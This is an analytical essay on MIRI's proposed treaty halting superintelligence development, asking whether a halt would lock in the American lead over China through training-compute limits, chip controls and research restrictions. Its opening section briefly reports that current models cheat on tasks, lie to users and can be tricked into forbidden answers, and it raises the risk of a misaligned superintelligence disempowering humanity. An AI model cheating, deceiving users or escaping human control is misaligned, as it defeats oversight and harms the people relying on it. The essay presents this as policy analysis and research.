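# Would a halt on superintelligence lock in the American lead and keep China out?

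## The proposed halt and the objection that it favours the leader

Superintelligence means an AI system substantially better than humans at all or virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but many AI companies say they intend to build systems that surpass humans in every area, and some researchers want governments to stop them until someone knows how to do it safely. In November 2025, four staff members at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, proposed a treaty to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, meaning an agreement to stop AI development that leads toward superintelligence until it can proceed safely.

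American companies have better models than Chinese companies and far more of the advanced chips. The United States would therefore enter such a halt as the leading state, meaning the one ahead when the agreement is made, and China would enter as the trailing state, its nearest rival. A common objection is that a halt would lock in the American lead and that China would refuse to join.

MIRI's draft treaty would stop most training of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but would leave most inference alone. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The total for one model is its training compute, and frontier models generally need a great deal of it. Inference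 is running a model after training, as when a chatbot answers a question. A company trains a model more or less once, then runs it many millions of times.

### Why MIRI wants a halt

The case for a halt starts from how AI models are trained. A model's behaviour emerges from the adjustment of hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, rather than from instructions that engineers write line by line. Nobody can read a model's goals from its weights or set those goals by hand. Scher and colleagues think the companies are not on track to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, before someone builds a superintelligence. They point out that users can trick existing models into giving forbidden answers, and that the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Humanity can survive these faults in today's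 systems, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals could disempower humanity permanently, leaving no chance to try again.

How likely that is remains in dispute. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, is much gloomier, describing catastrophe as the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The draft does not try to prove this in full. It argues that a 10% chance would be reason enough for governments to act, since they impose strict precautions on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely.

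In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher compared several futures, including a lightly regulated world much like the present one and a world in which states slow each other down with threats of sabotage. They found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except the one in which governments build an "off switch" for dangerous AI activity and then halt it. They think it would be no better to race ahead and use the American lead as a safety margin. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a 2025 talk about an early version of the treaty, the speaker estimated that this plan would buy a couple of months.

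### What the draft forbids and what it leaves alone

Article I flatly prohibits parties from developing superintelligence or letting anyone within their borders do so. This ban would be close to unenforceable on its own, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The treaty therefore limits things that inspectors can count. If a developer exceeds those limits without authorisation, the treaty presumes that the aim was superintelligence, whatever the developer says.

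The draft first limits training compute, prohibiting any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first show its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute to a new international inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve the run in writing, and the inspectorate can pause it if the model starts to show worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed when the treaty took effect. Without it, a company could keep improving an old frontier model instead of training a new one.

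These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit. According to MIRI's summary, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by that year, starting with GPT-4. The drafters set the limits low on purpose, because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins and because better methods keep getting more out of the same compute. They describe their figures as best guesses for negotiators to revise. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, they kept both main thresholds.

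To count operations, inspectors have to know where the chips are. The draft measures chips against the H100, an Nvidia processor made for AI work. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025, or roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has) would have to sit in a declared, monitored facility, and governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. On favourable assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that speed, an undeclared cluster just under the limit could reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, in a little over seven days, but would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level the treaty forbids.

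Owners would keep their chips and could go on using them to run existing models. Inspectors would check that they did nothing else. One method is to limit a data centre to slow cabling, because training with the algorithms of 2025 needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Where inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its AI chips would have to be switched off. The inspectorate would also track new chips from the factory onward.

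The limit on training compute would soon lose its effect if research went on as before. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. Over four years that compounds to a factor of 3^4, or 81, so a training run at the legal limit would then match one that uses about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. Progress also comes in jumps, and the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven by itself. The draft therefore restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Some of that work would continue under supervision and some would become illegal. This is probably the hardest part of the draft to accept, and Scher and colleagues say that restricting research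 is normally a bad idea.

People could still legally use the chatbots they already have. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or new materials, could continue, and the inspectorate could permit runs above the limit for things like self-driving vehicles. The treaty would leave inference mostly unrestricted, but this depends on a judgement, dated August 2025, that the models of the time did not obviously seem able, just by running, to do much of the research that leads to superintelligence. If that stops being true before anyone signs, the treaty would also need controls on inference, which would be considerably more intrusive.

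The agreement has no end date. The halt is expected to last as long as the safety problem does, potentially decades, with a review conference every three years. Suggested conditions for lifting it include an alignment field with a years-long record of solving its problems and a single, globally monitored project to take development further. The duration matters a great deal to the trailing state, because being behind for thirty years is much more serious than being six months behind for a year.

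### Why the plan fails without China

An American halt alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt on the rest of the world, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They think a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger people everywhere, so the halt has to cover every country.

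The authors' plan for a global halt depends on Washington and Beijing. If both join, the authors expect nearly all other states to follow, some because they come to share the fear, others for the security and access to AI infrastructure that members would enjoy. Holdouts would face export controls and sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on their AI facilities. All of this assumes that the two powers act together. Such pressure might work on a mid-sized country with a few data centres, but it is not a plan for dealing with China, and the authors do not present it as one. They call the two countries essential and write that the strategic interests of both must be accommodated.

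So a Chinese refusal would leave no coalition to do the enforcing.

### The objection

Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, put the objection as a question in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*: "Would Beijing pause while American firms held a lead?" Most versions are about that short. Written out in full, the reasoning has four premises:

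1. The United States is ahead of China in frontier AI.
2. A halt would preserve the gap.
3. The preserved gap would matter more to Beijing than what a halt gives it.
4. Nothing on offer would make up the difference.

So China would stay out.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government would sign today, because neither is worried enough about superintelligence. The objection that a halt favours the leader gives China in particular a separate reason to refuse, one that might still hold even if Chinese leaders became worried. MIRI does not accept this objection, and its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders and scientists as evidence that Beijing is willing to coordinate.

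The first premise, that the United States is ahead, is largely accepted, but it covers two leads that a halt could affect differently. The introduction to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, an exchange among China specialists, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for a narrow American lead in models. It also reports that the United States dominates advanced chips.

Much of the second premise depends on the kind of halt. A freeze lets each side keep what it has but forbids any improvement, while a ceiling sets one limit for everyone and lets those below it rise to it. People who raise the objection usually seem to picture a freeze. The MIRI draft has elements of both, and it lists among its costs that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which is nearly the reverse of premise 2.

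Premise 3 compares China's prospects with and without a halt. Without one, China could keep trying to catch up, but it would also risk the United States building superintelligence first. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examines the claim that China would expect near-total disempowerment in that case, with either the Communist Party falling or China ceasing to be a great power. A Chinese leader who believed this would have a strong reason to want a halt, whatever he thought about alignment.

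The fourth premise matters only if the third is true. Let L be what Beijing believes it would lose if the gap were preserved, G what it would gain from the halt itself, and C the value of any compensation, meaning anything a trailing state receives in return for accepting. On this simple accounting, China refuses when L > G + C. The third premise is that L is greater than G, and the fourth is that C cannot cover the difference, L − G. If G is larger than L, Beijing needs no compensation. If G is smaller, the size of the shortfall determines whether others can offer enough to reach a deal.

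The argument needs all four premises, and the sections below take them in this order.

### Refusing and cheating

Just before his question about Beijing, Amir asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. People often confuse the two questions, but refusing to join an agreement and carrying on openly is different from cheating, which means signing it and then training models in secret.

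Most of the provisions in the MIRI draft are meant to detect cheating. Besides tracking chips, it provides for inspections at 24 hours' notice, protection and asylum for whistleblowers, and interviews with researchers. These measures would not catch every violation. The authors think intelligence services can easily find a data centre of 100,000 chips and can probably find one of 10,000, but that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

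A member could also attempt breakout, which means openly abandoning the agreement and rushing to build what it forbade. Inspections give warning of this but cannot prevent it. The draft relies instead on enforcement and on a rule that a state must give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving.

The objection is that China would refuse to sign. If inspections worked perfectly and both sides could be certain of each other's compliance for thirty years, Amir's worry about Washington would disappear. But China would still be behind, and if the four premises are true it would still not sign. Perfect inspections could even make it less willing, because it could no longer sign and then catch up in secret. A trailing state that expects the leader to cheat has an extra reason to stay out, and better inspections can remove only that reason. If Beijing objects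 to the terms themselves, the terms would have to change.

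## How far the United States leads, in models and in chips

The United States is roughly half a year ahead of China in AI models and has about ten times as much computing power. Several teams have measured the lead in models, and most of their results fall between four and eight months. The figure for computing power is much rougher, and Washington could shrink that lead quickly by allowing more chip sales to China.

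Some recent claims put the American lead in models at well under half a year. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which became the first Chinese model to top the Frontend Code Arena, a ranking of how well models build websites. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called this "concerning" and warned that America could lose the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, whose own new model was part of the evidence.

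### How researchers count the months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measures the American lead in months. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and counts how long ago the best American model was no better. It compares models using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, and it treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and never fell below four. It peaked at 14 months because no Chinese model passed OpenAI's GPT-4 until May 2024. Every model at the top of the index in those three years was American.

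Epoch's newer figure is four months, averaged over January to late May 2026, but it measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them private. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed, so people often read the figure as a comparison of the two countries. That reading is only roughly right, since OpenAI has also published an open model and Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. These exceptions probably made little difference in the spring of 2026, because Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index, above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus at 149.1.

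The apparent drop from seven months to four comes mostly from a more lenient rule. ECI scores have margins of error, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. An open model counted as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had instead required the open model's actual ECI score to be higher, the lag would have been six months. In its previous comparison of open and closed models, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch found a three-month lag, so on this measure the lag has grown slightly.

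The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found somewhat longer lags. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked only two months behind. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched a model from the previous December in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a lag of six months. CAISI fixed its set of tests for DeepSeek V4 before seeing the results, which limited its room to favor American models. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* also points out that DeepSeek concedes a lag of three to six months in its technical paper.

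Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking ability alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports how GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its tests of models from 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It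 also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

Most of these government figures compare release dates, so they show the lag at its shortest. The gap narrows abruptly when a Chinese company releases a strong model, then widens as American companies keep improving theirs, until a better Chinese model appears. Epoch's averages include the time between releases, while headlines written in the week of a launch do not. This partly explains why some estimates of the lag are "weeks" and others are "half a year".

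### Why the gap can look smaller than it is

The most reassuring number for China is a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at just 2.7%, as Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports in the state-run Global Times. That sounds like a tie. Qi does not explain how Stanford calculated the figure, and a percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the test is. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, show how much:

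| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Repairing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

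The two models score three points apart in mathematics and 39 points apart on the hacking challenges. CAISI combines such results using a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The model's chance of success is p = σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference θ − δ is the logarithm of the odds of success. On CAISI's ability scale, 400 extra points multiply those odds by ten.

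GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on that scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. The same difference in ability produces a much smaller gap on an easy task, because DeepSeek's model has little room to improve. If it solves the task 97% of the time, GPT-5.5 solves it 99.8% of the time, a gap of less than three percentage points.

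A second problem is that developers can tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders cannot see. *How far behind are open models?*, by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares public and private tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's lenient estimate of four months would give about the eight months that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though this may be a coincidence. Private results are also biased, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is.

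Measuring the gap in months can also understate it, because each month of lag represents more capability when the leader is improving faster. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer), the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models without this ability have improved by six points a year. At six points a year, a seven-month lag equals 3.5 points. At 14, it equals about eight, which is the gap Epoch found between open and closed models in early 2026 and roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If American progress speeds up again, the gap in points could grow even if China stays seven months behind.

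For example, on 17 June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another score built from many benchmarks, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the best American model, scored 60. Despite this nine-point gap, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind, because it matched an OpenAI model from early March, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Kimi K3 narrowed the gap a month later, ranking third on the index behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

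For some purposes, a model either reaches a threshold or is of little use. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together in July and found that it could do much of the work of an attack on a web browser's software but could never finish (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On 41 known flaws, it never gained the ability to run any code it chose on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on an average of 20. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two strongest American models. These tests were preliminary, covered one kind of skill, and were run with the American models' safeguards switched off, but the results still suggest that the American lead is longer than a few weeks.

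### Whether the lead in models is shrinking

The American lead in models has certainly shrunk since 2022, when some experts put it at three years or more, as Chow recalls. The trend since about 2024 is much less clear. AISI's estimated range for the lag in hacking ability fell between 2025 and mid-2026, and CAISI found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 in July than for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. But Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models rose from three months to four. In an October 2026 analysis listed on *Open-weight models*, Epoch put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. That is towards the top of the range AISI reported in July, but the two organisations used different tests, so it is not good evidence that the gap widened between July and October.

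The case that the lead is disappearing rests mainly on what people can do with the newer Chinese models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and other paid tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. It contrasts them with DeepSeek's R1, which caused a sensation in January 2025 but which, it says, nobody used for valuable work. The Chinese models are also cheap. AISI estimated that, on tasks both models solved reliably, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per solved task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Customers who need only competent programming may not care which model is better at the hardest problems.

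The American lead looks more durable, however, on the hardest problems, which are the ones that matter for a halt on superintelligence. CFR suggests that this lead may even be growing, because American companies now use AI to speed up the development of their next models. Public measurements probably miss part of the lead, since Epoch can only score models with enough public results, and leading closed developers do not always release their best models. A reasonable estimate of the lead is six months, give or take two, with no clear trend over the past two years.

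### The lead in computing power

The United States is commonly said to have ten times as much computing power for AI as China. Astral Codex Ten's 2025 blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives this figure for the total FLOP available to each side, and its reasons are plausible. Nvidia, an American company, designs better chips than its Chinese rivals, and TSMC, in Taiwan, can make far more of them than Chinese factories can. American companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and the post finds no Chinese equivalent. But according to the post, this part of the argument comes mostly from personal conversations. The figure is best taken as an order of magnitude, and it is more than nine months old.

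Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are consistent with an American advantage of ten times or more. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, roughly 11 times the 5.8 × 10^24 it estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026. In the same data, xAI's largest run, Grok 4, used about 33 times as much compute as Alibaba's largest, Qwen3-Max. These figures cover single training runs rather than national totals, and Epoch labels all of the estimates speculative except the one for Kimi K2.5.

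Ten times the compute should give a lead of more than half a year. Astral Codex Ten estimates one to two years. Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, which gives a similar answer. At that rate, making up for a tenfold shortage of chips takes about 2.1 years, since 3^2.1 is roughly ten. But Chinese models trail by only about half that, or less. Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, using about an eleventh of the compute if Epoch's estimates are right.

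Part of the explanation is probably that ideas spread more easily than chips. The same blog post argues that most advances in training methods in one country soon reach the other, or that one side steals them. In its view, Chinese developers don't use their chips any more efficiently than American ones. Qi reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the American government to crack down on what he says is distillation by Chinese companies. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one, which is much cheaper than discovering everything from scratch. If this is how Chinese companies stay close, their progress depends partly on American models, and the lag in months would be a poor guide to how they would do alone.

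### Chip exports and the size of the lead

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since tightened the rules. According to Astral Codex Ten, Chinese developers in 2025 were training mostly on American chips, some stockpiled before the controls and others smuggled in, especially through Singapore and Malaysia. The American agency that enforces the controls had a budget of about $50 million a year for its work on chips, too little to stop the smuggling. Nvidia was lobbying for permission to sell directly to China, and the administration had repeatedly considered allowing it. The debate was still going on in September 2026, when Amodei urged the government to tighten the controls.

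The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected how much computing power the United States and China would each add during 2026. If nobody smuggled chips, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and if the US government allowed sales of the advanced chips then under discussion, it would add about twice as much.

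These ratios describe new chips, and the effect on the total is slower. Suppose that the United States starts with ten units of computing power and China with one, and that China adds one more unit over the year. If the United States adds f units for each Chinese one, its lead at the end of the year is (10 + f)/2:

| Projection for 2026 | American additions for each Chinese unit (f) | American lead in total compute afterwards |
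|---|---|---|
| No smuggling | 31 | about 20 times |
| Smuggling at its usual rate | 10 | 10 times |
| Sales of advanced chips allowed | about 2 | about 6 times |

The blog post's claim that the American advantage is "growing every day" is therefore true only if the controls work better than they did in 2025. The lead stays at ten with the usual smuggling and shrinks with open sales, probably by more than the table shows, because China would buy more than one extra unit if it could.

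The lead in making chips should last longer, since it does not depend on a licensing decision. According to the same post, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production, and its own shortage may end in the 2030s. This timeline is a guess, and China has a strong incentive to move faster. Until the shortage ends, Washington can partly choose the size of the American lead in computing power, so it could also offer Beijing access to chips in a negotiation.

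## Which advantages a halt would preserve and which it would erode

Whether a halt would preserve the American lead depends on whether it forbids all improvement (a freeze) or lets the trailing state advance to a common limit (a ceiling).

Suppose that the leading state's best AI system scores 100 on some test and the trailing state's best scores 80. Each state gains ten points a year if nothing stops it, so the trailing state is two years behind. Three years later, the scores would be as follows:

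| Rule | Leading state | Trailing state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 130 | 110 | 20 |
| Freeze | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Ceiling of 110 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Limit of 60 on new systems, old ones stay in use | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Limit of 60 on all systems, old ones scrapped | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The ceiling of 110 closes the gap because the leader reaches it after one year and then has to wait. With a ceiling of 300, the leader could keep improving for another 20 years. A ban on superintelligence alone would work roughly like the higher ceiling.

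A limit of 60 on new systems applies equally to both states, but in practice it preserves the gap between them because both already have systems above 60. The gap disappears only if they also scrap those older systems.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts this kind of low limit on new models and lets existing ones stay in use. But some of its rules for chips, chip factories and research would help China catch up.

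### Trained models

The draft treaty limits training, so models finished before it takes effect stay legal even if they exceed the limits. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirms that people could keep using these models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were 50 to 100 of those in mid-2025. They exempt them partly because many developers had already published the weights, and no government could stop people from using them.

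Under a halt, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their best models, and Moonshot and DeepSeek would keep theirs. Neither country's companies could train a general-purpose successor on the same scale, so the American lead of about six months would become a fixed difference in ability.

Under a halt, a training run at the legal limit would cost only about a million dollars, so plenty of Chinese companies could afford one, but they couldn't use it to build a model as good as the best American ones. This barrier to catching up is a side effect of caution about superintelligence, since MIRI hopes that models somewhat better than today's would still be safe.

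Negotiators could try to remove the American lead by making both sides delete their strongest models, but the United States would bear most of the loss. Inspectors could watch American companies erase their best models, which are closed, but most of the best Chinese models are open, so copies would survive all over the world.

### How long it would take to match an old model

China could match an old American model with a smaller training run if its researchers found ways to get more out of the same compute. If the American model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about the largest amount known in 2025, a Chinese developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would have to match it with 1/500 of the compute.

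If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of g each year, the 500-fold reduction needed to catch up takes ln 500 / ln g years. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold yearly gain, which gives about 5.7 years. MIRI mentions newer data suggesting much faster progress. With a sixfold yearly gain, for example, catching up would take about 3.5 years.

Both figures assume that research continues as before, but the draft restricts exactly the research that produces these gains and would ban much of it. Suppose that enough slipped through to improve efficiency by 20% a year. Matching the same model would then take 34 years. The table below gives the wait for three sizes of old model, using Epoch AI's compute estimates for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5:

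| Old model to match | Shortfall in compute | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year | 20% gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest runs of 2025 (5 × 10^26 FLOP) | 500 times | 5.7 years | 3.5 years | 34 years |
| GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) | 66 times | 3.8 years | 2.3 years | 23 years |
| Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10^24) | 5.8 times | 1.6 years | 1.0 year | 9.6 years |

Even a developer who discovered a better method would struggle to use it legally. The draft treaty permits only techniques on an approved list in runs above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors would check the code for others. MIRI expects the list to include methods invented before the treaty, while use of later ones would count as evidence of illegal research. Anyone with a secret improvement would have to stay below 10^22 FLOP, which is 50,000 times less compute than the largest old models used.

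These waits are rough estimates. They run from when the old model was trained, so any progress before the treaty took effect would shorten them. MIRI imagined a delay of one or two years between its proposal and the start of the treaty. At a threefold yearly gain, that delay would make the legal limit worth three to nine times as much. But American companies would train larger models in that time, which would lengthen the waits again.

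China would also keep its existing models, and for some time its best models, like America's, would be these older ones. Even at the threefold rate, new models within the limit would need 1.6 years of progress to match one that Moonshot released in January 2026, as the last row of the table shows.

### Other ways to catch up

Chinese companies have so far caught up much faster than this kind of calculation predicts, and some of the methods that may explain this would remain available during a halt.

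The quickest way to erode the American lead would be for an American company to publish the weights of its best model. The company could not replace what it gave away, so it would need a very good reason. It's also unclear whether the treaty would allow it. Article VIII forbids sharing banned research or providing "controlled tools", but Scher and colleagues don't specify whether an old model's weights would count.

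A halt would make stealing model weights more rewarding. At present, stolen weights soon lose much of their value because better models appear. If nobody could train a better model, one successful theft could close the gap between China and the United States for as long as the halt lasted.

American companies could also sell access to their models. Under Article XIII, governments gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner grants it. A Chinese customer could use an American model over the internet, but the seller could cut off the service at any time. A licensed copy in a Chinese data centre would bring China much closer to parity. The draft neither requires nor forbids such a licence, so one could be included in a deal on compensation.

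Chinese developers might instead rely on distilling American models. The draft counts distillation as training, so American inspectors would see the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP and could block the run by refusing to approve it if they recognised it as distillation.

Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval, and that is enough compute to improve an existing model substantially. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight for each token, or fragment of a word. A model with 30 billion active weights could therefore learn from more than 50 billion tokens of another model's answers without reaching the threshold. Scher and colleagues set their limits per run and don't specify whether several runs on the same model would add up. If they didn't, a company could repeat the process without limit. Negotiators would have to settle this, because the answer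 could determine whether the gap between American and Chinese models lasts.

People could also get more out of old models without changing their weights. Scher and colleagues expect someone might find new ways of prompting that make an old model much better at an important task. This would help both countries, but the Americans would apply the new prompts to better models.

### Chips already in data centres

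A tenfold lead in computing power would be worth much less for training during a halt. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 H100s could finish the largest legal training run in under 12 days, and that 100,000 could do it in about three hours. But the company with 100,000 chips could not build a bigger model under the draft. Both the United States and China could easily reach the draft's limit on training.

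The United States could still use the extra chips for inference, to serve more customers, run more copies of its models, or run them for longer on each problem. AI chips typically last only a few years, so how long this advantage lasted would depend on who bought the replacements.

Suppose that chips last five years and that the United States has ten units of computing power to China's one. The United States must buy two units a year to keep ten. If it buys only that much and China buys one unit a year, China will have five units after five years, and the American lead will have fallen from tenfold to twofold. If China can get only 0.2 units a year, the lead will stay tenfold.

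The draft would make it easier for China to buy chips than it is now. Article VI allows AI chip production to continue wherever inspectors can track the chips, and it presumes approval for sales between members of the treaty. Countries outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial. The inspectorate would still have to approve each transfer, with at least 14 days' notice, and Washington and Beijing could each veto its decisions. The draft does not oblige anyone to sell or require the United States to repeal its export controls.

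The treaty would also require China to register any smuggled chips it holds in large enough clusters, but not to give them back. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by 2025.

The two governments could also agree to limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The draft suggests allowing enough to replace old chips and permit modest growth, but it contains no rule for dividing the total between countries. If each country could only replace what it had, the limit would make a temporary American lead permanent. Equal shares would eventually remove that lead. Since a limit would need both governments' consent, China could refuse one that fixed its share at a tenth of America's.

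### Chip factories and designs

The draft would do much more to protect the lead in making chips. Washington and Beijing would both have to agree to each sale of chipmaking equipment, with no presumption of approval, after judging the risk that the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues are stricter here because a factory can keep producing chips for many years, and they worry that a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

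The most advanced chip factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print tiny patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. MIRI says China is trying to copy every step of the supply chain but progressing slowly. Under the draft, the United States could keep those machines out of China throughout the halt.

China would get the same veto. The rule also covers sales within a country, so Beijing could block new machines for a factory in Arizona. This would give China some bargaining power it lacks today, but a veto would hurt the United States less than China, since American companies already have access to advanced factories. Many of those factories are in Taiwan, which complicates matters further. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections and declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

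It isn't clear whether the treaty would let China build the missing machines itself. Article VIII restricts "advancements" in making AI chips and the design of "more performant or more efficient" ones, but Scher and colleagues don't specify whether they mean better than anything in the world or better than what a particular country can make. If they mean the first, a Chinese company could lawfully work its way up to the level TSMC had already reached, and China could catch up while the leaders stood still. If they mean the second, Chinese engineers could not repeat work that others had already done, and the treaty would freeze the gap.

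I would expect this to be one of the hardest points to negotiate, since so much depends on it.

### What researchers know

Some of the American lead consists of knowledge that companies have never published. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that probably only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. The draft would stop them from teaching or publishing banned methods, or helping others use those methods. That would make it harder for ideas to spread from American companies to Chinese ones in the usual ways.

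Inspections would erode the American lead. Before a monitored run, an American company would have to show its training code and data to an inspectorate with Chinese staff. Inspectors could not take copies away, but they would remember some of what they saw. The draft also allows Chinese auditors to work inside some former American AI companies and Chinese officials to interview American researchers. The inspectorate must pass everything it learns to both governments. American inspectors would have the same access in China, but they would probably have less to learn. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information.

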